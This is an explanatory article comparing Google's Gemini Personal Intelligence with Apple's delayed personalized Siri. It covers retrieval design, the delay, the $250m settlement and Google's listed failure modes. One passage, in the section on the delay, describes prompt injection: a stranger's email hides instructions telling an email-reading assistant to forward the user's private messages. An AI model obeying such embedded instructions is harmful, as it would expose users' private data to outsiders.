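# Gemini's Personal Intelligence and Apple's Delayed Personalized Siri

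## Personal context and the events of January 2026

Personal Intelligence and Siri AI let an AI assistant answer questions using personal context, which is whatever the assistant can find out about its user from messages, email, photos, calendar, history and the screen. Google launched Personal Intelligence in January 2026 as an optional feature of its Gemini app. Apple released Siri AI in September 2026 as a rebuilt version of Siri, the voice assistant on the iPhone and Apple's other devices. The two products compete, although Apple built the AI models behind Siri AI in collaboration with Google.

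Suppose a friend recommended a restaurant in a message a few weeks ago, and the user has forgotten its name but wants to know whether it is open tonight. Answering requires the restaurant's name, which is in a private message on the user's phone, and its opening hours, which are public on the web. A chatbot that can search the web but has no personal context can look up any restaurant's hours, but it can't tell which restaurant the friend meant. It can ask for the name or list popular places, but the user still has to do the hard part, which is finding the name in old messages.

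Apple's own examples are similar. In the press release that introduced Siri AI, Apple (2026) used the first half of this request as an example, finding a restaurant that a friend had messaged about, and listed answers from the web as a separate ability. Two years earlier, Apple (2024) had combined both halves in one example. When a user asked "When is Mom's flight landing?", Siri would find the flight details in the user's data and check them against live flight tracking.

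Google's launch example is a trip to a tyre shop. In *Gemini introduces Personal Intelligence*, Woodward (2026), the Google vice president in charge of the Gemini app, describes standing in line there without knowing the tyre size for the family's 2019 Honda minivan. Woodward grants that any chatbot can find a tyre size these days, but the Gemini app also found the van's licence plate number in a Google Photos picture, which a chatbot without personal context could not have done. The app also suggested one set of tyres for daily driving and another for all weathers, referring to photos of family road trips to Oklahoma. The user can check the plate number by looking at the van, but the tyre suggestion rests on a guess about what matters to the user, who had not mentioned the trips.

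### Assistants and models

A model is a trained program that takes in text, and often images or sound, and produces text or other output. It has no connection to a phone by itself. An assistant is the product built around the model. It includes the screen and microphone, the search tools, the permissions, the links to other apps, and the software that selects what to send to the model. Siri is an assistant. Google uses the name Gemini for both a family of models and the assistant app that runs on them, which has caused a fair amount of confusion.

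Google helped make the Apple Foundation Models, Apple's own model family, which Apple calls "custom-built in collaboration with Google" in its technical account of the third generation. A phrase like "Siri powered by Gemini" can cause confusion because it suggests that Apple put Google's assistant inside the iPhone. Craig Federighi, Apple's head of software, rejected that reading at a press talk in June 2026. According to 9to5Mac's *Craig Federighi details Apple’s collaboration with Google for Siri AI*, he said that Apple runs none of the Gemini app's code and none of the models that Google deploys to its own customers.

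So two assistants can use related models and still behave quite differently. To answer the restaurant question well, an assistant must be able to search the user's messages, and its model must be able to tell a recommendation from a complaint.

### Retrieval and the context window

A model gets its general knowledge from training, which does not include the friend's message. Google does not train its models directly on a user's Gmail inbox or photo library, according to Woodward, and Apple also excludes users' private data from training. Even if the companies did train on this data, a model that finished training in the spring could not contain a message sent that autumn. The assistant therefore has to include the message with the user's question when it sends the question to the model.

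Models process text as tokens, each a word or a piece of a word, and the context window is the maximum number of tokens a model can take in at once. *Building Personal Intelligence* (Venkatachary, 2026), Google's white paper on the feature, gives a context window of 1 million tokens for Gemini 3, the model series behind the app at launch. A person's email and photos alone often exceed that limit "by orders of magnitude".

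A rough calculation makes this plausible. If an average email is 300 tokens and a person receives 30 a day, the window holds about 3,300 emails, or less than four months of mail. Ten years of mail at that rate is about 33 million tokens, not counting photos.

Retrieval is the way around the limit. The assistant searches a store of data for the items relevant to a request and hands only those to the model. For the restaurant question, the work goes roughly like this, though the details differ from one system to another:

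1. The assistant turns the request into a search, for messages from this friend about somewhere to eat.
2. It runs the search over an index, a catalogue of the user's items that it has prepared in advance, and gets back a handful of candidates.
3. It places the candidates in the context window beside the question, and the model picks out the name.
4. It looks up the restaurant's hours on the web.
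5. The model writes an answer from the message and the hours.

The second step is difficult because the friend may have written "you have to try the ramen place on Mill Street", which a search for the word "restaurant" would miss. Both companies therefore search by meaning as well as by keyword. Google uses dense retrieval, which represents each item as a long list of numbers, so that items with similar meanings get similar numbers. Apple uses the Spotlight Semantic Index, an extension of the search tool built into its devices. Neither is certain to find the right item, and Venkatachary lists incomplete retrieval among the known faults of Personal Intelligence. If the search returns the wrong message, the error can be hard to notice, because the opening hours the user gets are accurate but belong to a different restaurant.

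Apple showed a request of this kind to reporters in June 2026. Mike Rockwell, who leads Siri engineering, asked what everyone was bringing to a potluck lunch, and Siri AI collected the dishes from separate text messages. Rockwell then asked which drinks would go with the food. Tom's Guide's *Apple's Craig Federighi on Siri AI* (2026) reports that Siri used Apple's World Knowledge Service, its source of public information, for this second request. Apple controlled the demonstration, so it illustrates the design but gives little evidence of how often the design works.

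Some requests need many more private facts than the restaurant question does. Venkatachary gives the example of a user who wants a list of restaurants near the hotel on an upcoming trip. A good list depends on the hotel booking, the flight's arrival time, and the places the user has eaten at or saved for later. No single search returns all of that, and the data may again be too large for the context window. Google uses the term "context packing" for selecting and condensing personal data until it fits. According to Android Authority, the older Gemini app could already fetch individual emails and photos, but it did not reason across them.

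Retrieval is also limited to the data the assistant can access. The apps Woodward named at launch were Gmail, Photos, YouTube and Search. They didn't include text messages, so the Gemini app could have found a restaurant that the friend recommended by email, but probably not one recommended by text. Siri AI searches messages, email and photos. According to Apple, it covers other companies' apps only where their developers have connected them to Spotlight, so it may miss a recommendation sent through another messaging service.

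### On the device and in the cloud

With on-device processing, the model runs on the user's phone or laptop and the data stays there, but the device's chip and memory limit the model's size. With cloud processing, the model runs in a data centre and can be much larger, but the request has to be sent there, along with any personal data it contains.

A model's size usually means its number of parameters, the values that training adjusts. The smaller of Siri AI's two on-device models has 3 billion parameters. According to Apple, the larger has 20 billion but activates only 1 to 4 billion at a time. The device keeps most of this model in storage and loads parts into working memory as needed. Three other models run on servers and handle heavier work.

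Some requests are handled entirely on the device, Federighi told reporters in the talk that 9to5Mac covered. When a request needs more, software called the System Orchestrator sends it to models on Private Cloud Compute, a server system Apple designed so that nobody, including Apple, can store or read what users send. In the restaurant example, the phone searches the user's messages locally because the Spotlight index works only there. Whether the message then leaves the phone depends on how much help the model needs to interpret it.

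Google, by contrast, already stores a Gmail user's email on its servers. Woodward presents this as an advantage because the user does not have to send sensitive data anywhere new. Having the data on its servers also means that Personal Intelligence does not need a particular phone, and it worked on the web, Android and iPhones from the start. Processing data in the cloud therefore takes an iPhone message out of the place where its owner keeps it, but does not move a Gmail message.

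### From the 2024 promise to the 2026 release

On 10 June 2024 Apple announced Apple Intelligence, its name for the AI features in its operating systems, including a more personal Siri that it then failed to deliver on time. On 12 January 2026 Apple and Google said in a joint statement (Google, 2026) that the next generation of Apple's models would build on Google's Gemini models and cloud technology. Google launched Personal Intelligence on 14 January. Apple announced Siri AI on 8 June and released it with iOS 27 on 14 September, as a beta in English (Apple, 2026).

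Apple's 2024 promise for Siri had three parts: personal context, onscreen awareness, and action inside apps. Onscreen awareness meant that Siri could use whatever the user was looking at. If a friend texted a new address, for example, the user could say "Add this address to his contact card." Action inside apps covered tasks such as sending Saturday's barbecue photos to a named friend. Apple scheduled the first Apple Intelligence features for that autumn and some of the others over the course of the following year. It released Apple Intelligence in October 2024 without the personalized Siri.

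The new Siri that Apple announced in June 2026 was recognisably the same product it had promised in 2024. Fortune (2026) described it as fulfilling the improvements Apple had first promised then. In 2024, Apple said a user could say "Play that podcast that Jamie recommended" and Siri would work out whether the tip had come by text or email. Axios' *Apple's Siri AI is both cool and 2 years too late* reports that finding and playing a podcast someone had recommended in a message was again among the examples two years later. Axios added that Apple's rivals had by then moved on to agents, AI systems that carry out longer tasks by themselves.

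The joint statement of January 2026 was two short paragraphs long. It described a multi-year collaboration and promised "a more personalized Siri coming this year", without naming a month or listing features. Personal Intelligence, announced the same month, was already a working product, though few people could use it at first. Google rolled it out over a week as a beta for US subscribers to its paid AI Pro and AI Ultra plans. It was off by default and unavailable to business and school accounts.

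Commentators immediately compared Personal Intelligence with Apple's delayed personalized Siri and concluded that Google had shipped what Apple had promised nineteen months earlier. Some also thought Personal Intelligence might be a preview of the new Siri, which Google's technology would soon power. Outsiders could not check that second idea until 8 June, when Apple gave developers a first version of Siri AI to test.

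## Why Apple's personalized Siri was delayed

Apple postponed the personalized Siri because it failed too often. Craig Federighi has said so on the record, and people who attended an internal meeting in March 2025 told Bloomberg how often it failed. The accounts differ on how finished the software was when Apple first showed it and how much of it Apple later threw away.

### The promise and the advertising

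The three abilities that Apple announced in June 2024 (personal context, onscreen awareness and action inside apps) depended on each other. To play a podcast that Jamie recommended, for example, Siri needs personal context to find it and an action inside an app to play it. Federighi described a similar example in an interview for TechRadar's *This is what really happened with Siri and Apple Intelligence* (2025). Siri would search an index on the device and play the result through app intents, which are functions that an app's developer makes available for Siri to call. He said this combination was the piece Apple had not delivered.

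In its June 2024 press release, Apple mostly described these abilities in the future tense and said that onscreen awareness would reach more apps "over time". But a picture caption in the same release described hundreds of in-app actions as something Siri could already do, such as finding books that a friend had suggested.

The advertising for the iPhone 16, which went on sale in September 2024, was even less careful. Apple made its AI features a key selling point of the phones, which otherwise had few major changes. According to Tom's Guide's *Apple agrees $250m settlement over Siri class action lawsuit*, commercials with the actor Bella Ramsey showed an upgraded Siri using features that customers did not have.

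Buyers got some of what Apple had announced. They could type to Siri, ask it how to use their phone, and let it pass questions to ChatGPT. Axios' *Delays cast a cloud over Apple Intelligence* (2025) put most of the delivered features, such as custom emoji and writing help, in the "nice-to-have bucket". The excitement in 2024 had come from the delayed features, especially the demonstration about a mother's flight.

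### How the date moved

Apple gave few firm dates in public. Several of the more specific dates come from Bloomberg's reporting, including an article that The Edge Malaysia ran as *Apple’s Siri chief calls AI delays ugly and embarrassing, promises fixes* (2025).

| Date | Expected release | Who gave the date |
|---|---|---|
| June 2024 | Some Apple Intelligence features "over the course of the next year" | Apple, in public |
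| June 2024 | December 2024, or else spring 2025 | Apple internally, as Federighi said a year later |
| February 2025 | May 2025 instead of April, with iOS 18.5 | Bloomberg |
| 7 March 2025 | "In the coming year" | Apple, in public |
| June 2025 | 2026 | Apple, in public |
| January 2026 | "This year" | Apple and Google, in public |
| February 2026 | Spring 2026 with iOS 26.4, but some features might slip | Bloomberg |
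| June 2026 | With iOS 27 | Apple, in public |

Some later articles date the original promise to March 2025, but that is when Apple announced the postponement. Axios' *Apple confirms delay for AI-enhanced Siri* (2025) reported the company's statement that day: "It's going to take us longer than we thought to deliver on these features." Apple's phrase "in the coming year" could have meant the next twelve months or the next calendar year. Apple used it again at its developers' conference in June 2025 and only afterwards confirmed that it meant 2026.

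Siri barely featured at that conference. Dipanjan Chatterjee, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, told Fortune (2025) that the silence about it was "deafening". Federighi told TechRadar that Apple had learned not to announce a date until the new software worked well enough in-house. He joked that he could have demonstrated it on the spot but wasn't going to.

In February 2026, Bloomberg reported that access to personal data was the feature most likely to be delayed again. Google had launched Personal Intelligence, which is built on such access, a month earlier. Apple's whole upgrade missed the spring and arrived in September, 27 months after Apple first announced it. It was still on time by Apple's public schedule, which since June 2025 had promised only a 2026 release.

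### What Apple's executives said

Federighi gave the fullest explanation on the record in an interview with TechRadar. Apple had planned two versions of the software underneath Siri, which he called V1 and V2. V1 was working shortly before the June 2024 conference, and the videos Apple showed there were of V1. V2 was a "deeper end-to-end architecture" that Apple already saw as its eventual goal.

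After the conference, Apple's engineers spent months getting V1 to work with more app intents and improving its search. V1 improved, but by spring 2025 Apple had concluded that more time would not make it good enough, so it announced the delay and moved to V2.

Federighi said that V1 was "sort of half of the V2 architecture" and that V2 extends the same design across all of Siri. V1 probably attached a new system to the old Siri, with each handling some requests. Requests that needed both systems could fail when passed between them, which would explain why Federighi credited V2's better quality to its being "more homogeneous". This is an inference, because he did not say which requests failed or why.

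Federighi was blunter about the result in a Wall Street Journal interview the same week. The Verge's *Craig Federighi confirms Apple’s first attempt at an AI Siri wasn’t good* (2025) quotes him, "This just doesn't work reliably enough to be an Apple product." heise online's *Apple software boss* reports that he also denied that the Siri of 2024 had been vaporware, a product that a company announces but doesn't have.

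In June 2026, Mike Rockwell, by then in charge of Siri, gave reporters a somewhat different account, according to 9to5Mac's *Apple explains why Siri’s major iOS 27 overhaul took so long*. He said Apple had built a first version the year before that was "incremental on top of the original Siri" and added tool calling, which lets a model operate other software. It worked, but Apple didn't think it delivered the experience it wanted, so the team "tore it to the ground" and rebuilt Siri on Apple's new models.

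This is hard to reconcile with what Federighi told TechRadar in 2025, that V2 was not a fresh start and built on the work done for V1. The plan may have changed in between. Apple had V2 running in June 2025, but by January 2026 it had agreed to base its next models on Google's, and what began as an extension of V1 may have become a rebuild around those models. That would also help explain why the release slipped from spring 2026 to September. But neither man has described such a change, and Rockwell was presenting a new product at the time, which "rebuilt from the ground up" makes sound more attractive. I think the reliability problem is well established, but the extent of the rebuild is uncertain.

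### What people inside Apple told reporters

In March 2025, Robby Walker, the senior director then overseeing Siri, told its staff that the new features worked properly only two-thirds to 80% of the time, according to people with knowledge of the meeting who spoke to Bloomberg on condition of anonymity. He also showed examples of the features working, in which Siri found his driver's licence number, picked out photos of a particular child, and put content into an email and added the recipients.

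Siri's success rate can easily fall into that range when a request has several steps. If Siri has to understand the request, find the right message and carry out the right action, and gets each step right 90% of the time, it will complete about 73% of requests (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9). To complete 95%, it would need to get each step right more than 98% of the time. These numbers are illustrative, not Apple's, but errors that compound this way can leave a feature months from release even if it looks good in a demonstration.

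Bloomberg also reported that Apple had only a "barely working prototype" when it presented the features in June 2024, and that the presentation used a video mock-up. Federighi told the Wall Street Journal that Apple had shown real software. Both can be true, since a barely working prototype is still real software. Federighi had reason to stress that the software existed, because customers had sued Apple over the advertising three months earlier. Bloomberg's sources were anonymous, and some may have had grievances. The two accounts agree on the cause of the delay.

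Walker also made two points that Apple's executives did not make in public. He said the marketing communications department had wanted to promote the features before they were ready, which made the delay worse. He also warned that even a release the following year was not certain, because Siri would have to compete with other Apple projects whose deadlines were now more urgent.

In *Apple Is Delaying the ‘More Personalized Siri’ Apple Intelligence Features*, Willison, a software developer outside Apple, had a "hunch" that the company delayed the features because it was worried about prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions to the model in material it reads. For example, an assistant that can read email and act in other apps might obey a stranger's email telling it to forward the user's private messages. Any assistant of this kind faces this risk, but Federighi, Walker and Rockwell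 all gave quality as the reason for the delay.

### Changes in leadership

Within two weeks of announcing the delay, Apple was preparing to take Siri away from John Giannandrea, its head of AI. The Japan Times (2025), republishing another Bloomberg report based on unnamed sources, said that chief executive Tim Cook had lost confidence in Giannandrea's ability to turn research into products. Rockwell, who had created the Vision Pro headset, took over Siri and would report to Federighi.

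On 1 December 2025 Apple announced that Giannandrea was stepping down and would retire the following spring. Amar Subramanya joined as vice president of AI, responsible for the Apple Foundation Models, and also reports to Federighi. Federighi therefore oversaw both the assistant and its models, which Apple had previously split between two executives. Six weeks later Apple and Google announced their collaboration.

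### The withdrawn advertisement and the lawsuit

Apple took down the video of one of its 2024 Siri advertisements after announcing the delay, months into the campaign. John Gruber, who writes the Apple blog Daring Fireball and is usually sympathetic to the company, argued that the delay mattered less than how Apple had promoted the feature. "The fiasco is that Apple pitched a story that wasn't true," he wrote, as quoted by Axios. The same month, Google began letting users connect their search history to the Gemini app, an early step towards Personal Intelligence.

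Peter Landsheft, an iPhone buyer, sued Apple in a federal court in California on 19 March 2025, and the court later combined seven similar cases with his. According to 9to5Mac's *iPhone users could get up to $95 per device*, the plaintiffs alleged that Apple had promoted AI capabilities that "will not exist for two or more years". Siri AI came out 18 months after the suit, somewhat sooner than they had alleged. Apple asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing in part that the buyers had not shown that they relied on its statements. The two sides settled before trial, after three rounds of mediation.

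Apple agreed to pay $250 million, as Gioino (2026), in *Apple promised a smarter Siri, but a lawsuit says it didn’t deliver*, reported for Fortune. The court filing, the *Class Action Settlement Agreement and Release* (2026), confirms the sum and sets out who can claim. It covers US residents who bought one of the following phones in the United States between 10 June 2024 and 29 March 2025, other than for resale:

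- an iPhone 15 Pro or 15 Pro Max
- any iPhone 16 model, including the 16e

Claimants must also confirm that they expected an Apple Intelligence feature for Siri when they bought the phone and did not receive it. Apple denies any wrongdoing.

The standard payment is $25 per phone, but it will be lower if claims exceed the money available and higher, up to $95, if they fall short of it. Lawyers' fees and the costs of running the settlement come out of the $250 million first. In *Delayed Siri Features Settlement*, Tsai (2026) quotes the developer Manton Reece, who guessed that the fees would be 25%, or $62.5 million. That would leave $187.5 million before other costs, enough to pay $25 each for 7.5 million phones. Tom's Guide puts the number of eligible users at up to 36 million. If all of them claimed for one phone, each would get about $5. The payment could reach $95 only if people claimed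 for fewer than 2 million phones.

Tsai, a Mac developer, thought $25 was poor consolation for someone who had spent $800 or more on a phone to get the missing features, but he couldn't think of a good alternative. A refund months later is of little use to someone who no longer has their old phone.

As of early December 2026, buyers can still file claims. MacRumors' *Apple's Siri Settlement* (2026) gives 21 December as the proposed deadline and 24 February 2027 as the date of the final approval hearing, so nobody will be paid before the hearing. The settlement does not resolve separate lawsuits by Apple's shareholders, according to Top Class Actions.

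### What Apple released in September 2026

Apple released Siri AI as an English-only beta on 14 September 2026, alongside iOS 27 and the matching updates for its other devices. Two weeks later, Christoffel (2026) reported in *Siri AI is available on newer Apple devices only* that it still required a newer iPhone, iPad, Mac, Apple Watch or Vision Pro and was available only in certain parts of the world, which did not include the European Union.

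Apple also expanded the product during the delay. In June 2025 Federighi told TechRadar that building a chatbot had never been Apple's goal. But Siri AI has its own app, holds longer conversations, and competes more directly with ChatGPT, as Fortune noted when Apple unveiled it. Bloomberg had reported in March 2025 that Apple was planning a more conversational Siri for 2027, after releasing the delayed features. Customers waited more than two years for the features they had seen advertised, but got them together with an upgrade that Apple had apparently meant to release later.

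## How Gemini's Personal Intelligence finds and uses personal data

Personal Intelligence reached its first users eight months before Siri AI did, and Google published a white paper on its design at launch. In the paper, Venkatachary describes two main parts, a Gemini model and new software called the Personal Intelligence engine, which connects the model to Gmail, Google Photos and the user's other Google apps. The model sends the engine a request for data, the engine fetches it, and the model uses it to write an answer. Google designed the engine to serve Google Search as well as the Gemini app.

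Venkatachary's white paper describes what Google built but gives no measurements of how well it works. It does list known faults, most of which are easier to understand once the steps are clear.

### Deciding whether to search

According to Google's product page, *Personal Intelligence*, the Gemini app first checks whether the user's past chats, standing instructions or connected apps could help with the answer. Many requests, such as how long to boil an egg, need no personal data, and searching the user's email first would only slow down the answer.

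The user can often tell whether the app is using personal data. General questions get a faster reply, while personal ones may bring up the word "Personalizing" as the app searches. With the slower models, the user can press "Answer now" to shorten the wait. According to a Google help page, the user can also turn Personal Intelligence off for a single chat or ask for an answer again without it.

Venkatachary's request for restaurants near the hotel on an upcoming trip clearly needs personal data, because it doesn't include the city, the dates or the hotel's name.

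### Searching the apps

The model searches by producing a tool call, a short piece of structured text that specifies a tool and what to search for. Other software runs the search and places the results in the model's context window. The model then either answers or makes another call.

For the restaurant request, the model looks for the trip in recent emails. Suppose it finds a booking for a hotel in Lisbon and a flight that lands at 9.40 on Thursday evening. It needs these details to look for restaurants in the right neighbourhood and to prefer ones that serve late on Thursday. It also searches for past restaurant reservations to infer what the user likes. Venkatachary calls this way of searching "agentic", which usually means the model chooses its next step instead of following a fixed script.

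The four connected apps Google named at launch cover more data than their names suggest. According to Google's help page, by March 2026 "Search" included saved data from Maps and Shopping, and the Gmail connection covered Google Workspace, which includes Calendar and Drive. A restaurant the user saved in Maps can therefore appear on the Lisbon list.

Photos requires more setup. The user has to turn on Face Groups, which sorts pictures by who is in them, and identify their own face. They also have to let Google estimate where a photo was taken if the file doesn't record it. Without these settings, the model may be unable to identify the user or the city in a picture of four people outside a restaurant, which makes the picture much less useful.

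### Matching by meaning

Dense retrieval, which Google uses to search by meaning, relies on embeddings, lists of numbers that a specialised model produces. The white paper names Google's version, Gemini Embeddings, without explaining it, but the general method is well known. An embedding model is trained on pairs of texts that belong together, such as a question and the passage that answers it. Training adjusts the model until the embeddings in each pair are close together and those of unrelated texts are far apart.

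To compare two embeddings, a system can treat each as an arrow and measure the angle between them. The usual score is the cosine of that angle:

similarity(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

Here a · b means multiplying the two lists number by number and adding up the results, and |a| and |b| are the lengths of the arrows. A score of 1 means the arrows point the same way, and a score near 0 means the texts are largely unrelated.

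Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of numbers, but this example uses three invented ones. The search "restaurants I have liked" becomes (0.8, 0.5, 0.1), and an email reading "Your table for two at Lucia's is confirmed" becomes (0.9, 0.3, 0.2). Multiplying the matching numbers and adding the results gives 0.72 + 0.15 + 0.02 = 0.89. Dividing that by the lengths of the two arrows, about 0.95 and 0.97, gives a similarity of about 0.97. An email about a parcel delivery, at (0.1, 0.2, 0.9), scores only about 0.31. The table booking scores much higher even though it doesn't contain the word "restaurant".

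A system of this kind normally computes the embeddings of stored items in advance, so it only has to embed the search when a request arrives. Google probably does the same. It warns on its help page that when a user deletes or changes an email or photo, the change may take days to affect the Gemini app. Google doesn't give a reason for the delay, but an index that it updates only occasionally would explain it.

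Embeddings capture what a text is about better than they capture its details. "I love steak" and "I don't eat steak" can have similar embeddings because both are about steak. A booking reference has little meaning to capture, so keyword search is a better way to find it.

### Fitting the results into the context window

At 30 emails a day, a mailbox reaches 40,000 emails in less than four years. At 300 tokens each, those emails total 12 million tokens, twelve times Gemini 3's one-million-token context window. The user's photos, calendar and search history add to that total.

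Suppose the engine divides the mail into 250-token passages and gives the model the 60 that match best. Those passages total 15,000 tokens, which is 1.5% of the window and 0.125% of the mailbox. These figures are illustrative, since Google does not say in the white paper how many passages the engine returns or how long they are.

The mailbox in this example contains 48,000 passages, and the model receives only the 60 that rank highest. Suppose the user booked a hotel in Lisbon in March, cancelled it, and booked another across the city in April. If the first confirmation ranks 12th and the second ranks 61st, the model receives only the first and will recommend a week of dinners near the cancelled hotel. A more capable model would probably do no better, because nothing in the 15,000 tokens it receives indicates that there is a second hotel.

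The engine could return more passages, but even the 4,000 such passages that would fill the context window cover only a twelfth of the mailbox. Longer inputs also take more time to process, and Venkatachary describes speed and quality as a trade-off that Google is constantly adjusting. Returning more passages would also bring in more irrelevant ones, which is a problem because the model already tends to infer too much from what it retrieves.

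Context packing involves condensing data as well as selecting it. If the user has made 200 restaurant reservations, the confirmation emails come to 60,000 tokens, four times the budget in the example. A sentence like "usually books small Italian or Vietnamese places for two, around 7.30" takes about twenty tokens and is nearly as useful for planning dinners in Lisbon. The white paper's passage on training mentions "summaries, excerpts and inferences" that help answer prompts, so Google's systems evidently produce such text.

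Condensing can lose important details. If the user chose half of those restaurants to suit a vegetarian friend, the sentence above leaves that out.

### Reasoning and answering

The model then uses the hotel's address and the flight's arrival time to rule out some restaurants, and the user's past bookings, photos, chats, Search queries and YouTube history to help rank the rest. Venkatachary says this requires a model that can follow nuance in personal data, such as how family members are related, and that Gemini 3 does this better than its predecessors.

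According to Woodward, the Gemini app will try to mention or explain the personal information behind an answer, and the user can ask for more detail if it doesn't. This is the best protection against the wrong-hotel mistake, because a list headed "near the hotel you booked on 3 March" gives the user a chance to notice the error.

Woodward's questions at the tyre shop were simpler. The Gemini app found the van's plate number in a photo and helped identify its trim, the exact version of the model, by searching Gmail. Together, these details identified the van for the shop. Each came from a separate search, and the app had little reasoning to do once it had found the right photo and email.

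Finding the right photo may have been the hard part, because a family's photo library can contain many licence plates, including those of hire cars and nearby strangers' cars. Woodward doesn't describe how the app identified the right one.

The app had to reason to suggest tyres, because no email or photo showed which ones the family should buy. It also looked up the tyres' ratings and prices. Venkatachary names retrieving specific details and reasoning across many sources as the core strengths of Personal Intelligence, and most requests use both.

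### What was new in January 2026

The older Gemini app could fetch single items. For example, a user could type "@Gmail" and ask for a flight's details. The app could also draw on past chats. People who had set up the older connections could keep them after the launch, but Woodward's post describes what they offered as "basic information retrieval".

The new version covers more of Google's apps, can combine what it finds in them, and no longer needs the user to say where to look. Google and Bloomberg Law's *Google Gemini Can Proactively Analyze Gmail, Photos, Searches* (2026) both used the word "proactively" for this. At launch, it meant the app would search without being told to once the user had asked it something, but the app did not yet start conversations by itself.

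By this standard, the Lisbon restaurants in Woodward's story are a better example of the change than the licence plate. Someone who had connected Google Photos to the older version could probably have got the plate number if they had thought to ask for a picture of the van. To get the restaurant suggestions, they would have had to look up the hotel, the flight and a few past reservations one at a time, then put them together in a new request.

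### The mistakes Google lists

Venkatachary lists eight kinds of mistake, with at least one example of each. The white paper doesn't trace them to particular steps, but the design suggests where most of them begin.

**Overpersonalization**, the problem Google lists first, occurs when the model gives too much weight to something true that the search found about the user. It can begin with the decision to use personal data at all. For example, when a user with an upcoming marathon asks what kind of socks to buy, the model assumes that they want running socks. A user who likes coffee shops asks for a trip to Australia and gets an itinerary built around coffee shops. An email about a job can lead the model to keep mentioning that the user is a software engineer.

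This will be hard to fix with a simple rule. The white paper's opening example is someone who searches for "running shoes" and would rather see the brands and styles they prefer than a list of bestsellers. So personal history is supposed to shape the answer about shoes but not the one about socks, even though the two requests are worded almost the same way.

Some mistakes probably start with the search. Google's example of **incomplete information** is a user who asks for a summary of last month's activities and gets only a fraction of them. Retrieval suits questions that a few items can answer, but this summary would have to draw on hundreds. At 30 emails a day, a month of mail is about 270,000 tokens, and the sixty passages from the earlier example would cover less than 6% of it.

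The search may also be the cause when the model **treats a purchase as a completed action**. For example, a user buys the first book in a series and returns it the next day, but the model recommends the second. The order confirmation contains the book's title, so it matches a search about reading. The refund message may contain only an order number, so the search can miss it. Even if the search returns both messages, the model still has to connect them. The same error can happen with a cancelled reservation.

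**Missed life changes** are a more painful version of the problem. Google's example is a suggestion to book an anniversary dinner with a partner the user has since left. A long relationship leaves years of photos, bookings and messages, many of which match a search for anniversary plans. The separation may have left only a few emails that match the search poorly, or nothing in Google's apps at all, in which case better retrieval wouldn't help.

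The model can mistake another person's interests for the user's, often because the data is misleading. If a user buys heavy metal tickets as a birthday present for a brother, the model may start suggesting heavy metal concerts, since the receipt is in the user's inbox and has the user's name on it. The same can happen when household members share a YouTube account. Woodward gives the example of a parent who has hundreds of photos taken at a golf course out of love for a son who plays, and even a person looking at the photos would need to be told that the parent doesn't love golf.

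The model also **misreads relationships**. Even with the right messages, it may mistake a mother for a grandmother when the emails are ambiguous, or label a sibling as a friend.

**Mixed-up dates** look like a reasoning fault too. In Google's example, the model treats a future deadline for a graduate programme as past. An email may say "applications close on 15 January" without giving a year, so to read it correctly the model has to compare the deadline with the day the email arrived and today's date. A student who believed the answer could miss the deadline, which makes this potentially the most serious mistake on the list.

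Google's usual remedy for these faults is for the user to correct the app with a message like "I don't like golf", but the app sometimes **forgets corrections**. A user who says "I don't usually eat steak" might get a steakhouse recommendation a week later. A correction in a chat becomes another piece of personal data that the system has to find when it is relevant; it does not retrain the model. According to Venkatachary, the app tends to miss corrections when the later request is ambiguous. This makes sense, since "Where should we eat on Friday?" contains nothing about steak.

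To make the Gemini app forget something, users need to delete every chat that contains the information and disconnect the app it came from, according to Google's help page. If they do only one of these, the Gemini app may find the information again in a remaining chat or the connected app.

Google's model is supposed to avoid assumptions about sensitive matters, such as the user's health, unless the user brings them up. Venkatachary gives no error rates for any of the eight faults, so users can't tell from the list how often to expect a mistake.

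### From paying Americans to most of the world

Google widened access to Personal Intelligence quickly in 2026. Google's *Release Notes* (2026) for the Gemini app date its introduction to 20 January, near the end of the week-long rollout that followed Woodward's announcement.

Personal Intelligence came to Google Search the same month. Subscribers to AI Pro and AI Ultra could connect Gmail and Photos to AI Mode, Search's conversational mode (Google, *Personal Intelligence in AI Mode in Search*). AI Mode already split each prompt into sub-topics and researched each one with many queries, a technique called query fan-out (SiliconANGLE, 2026). Some of those queries could now go to the user's inbox as well as the web. For example, someone shopping for a coat could get suggestions that took account of a flight confirmation for Chicago in March.

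Google then extended the feature to free users in the United States in AI Mode, the Gemini app and the Chrome browser, announcing the change in *Bringing the power of Personal Intelligence to more people* (17 March 2026). One of the article's examples is a traveller changing planes, who gets meal suggestions based on the foods they like, their two gates, the walk between them and the time left before boarding.

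On 14 April Google expanded the feature to most other countries. Thurrott's *Google Delivers Personal Intelligence in Gemini (Mostly) Worldwide* reported that subscribers to AI Plus, Pro and Ultra could use it in every language the Gemini app supports, but not in the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the United Kingdom. Android Authority's *Gemini's most personal feature is making its biggest expansion yet* (2026) said Google had promised it to free users worldwide "in the next few weeks". In Malaysia, one of the new countries, Google offered the same four connections as in the United States (Google, 2026).

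By September, Google's product page no longer listed a subscription as a requirement. Users had to be over 18 and have a personal account. Google still called the feature a beta and had added Nigeria to the places where it was unavailable.

### More apps and newer models

In March, Google also let users import their preferences and chat history from rival AI apps into the Gemini app. In May, it began connecting the app to other companies' services, starting with OpenTable, Canva and Instacart, according to Google's release notes. Through OpenTable, users in the United States could book a table at a restaurant Gemini suggested.

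Google released personalised images later. According to the white paper, visual answers carry particular risks of inaccuracy, and Google wanted to test them further before a broad release. On 29 June, Sharon (2026), a product manager for the Gemini app, announced that all eligible users in the United States could create personalised images for free. The feature connects Personal Intelligence to Google Photos and to Nano Banana, Google's image generator.

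*Google brings Gemini Personal Intelligence to Android Auto* (Bonifacic, 2026) reported on 20 October that Personal Intelligence had come to Android Auto, Google's software for using a phone through a car's screen, and would come later to cars with Google built in. In November, the Gemini app gained a connection to Google Wallet. AI Mode got the same connection little more than a week later (Schenck, 2026, *Google Search AI Mode adds Wallet Personal Intelligence*).

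*A more tailored Google Search that's uniquely yours* (Stein, 2026) announced AI Mode's connection to Wallet on 23 November, with connections to Drive and the Gemini app due within weeks. *Google Search Now Connects to Wallet, Drive and Gemini for Personalised Answers* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that AI Mode can read a user's financial information, for example to suggest which credit card earns the most on a purchase, but cannot move money. Google also plans to add a "Personalization" icon below tailored answers to show the context that AI Mode used. A user who spots an outdated assumption can then correct it with a reply such as "I'm no longer a vegetarian."

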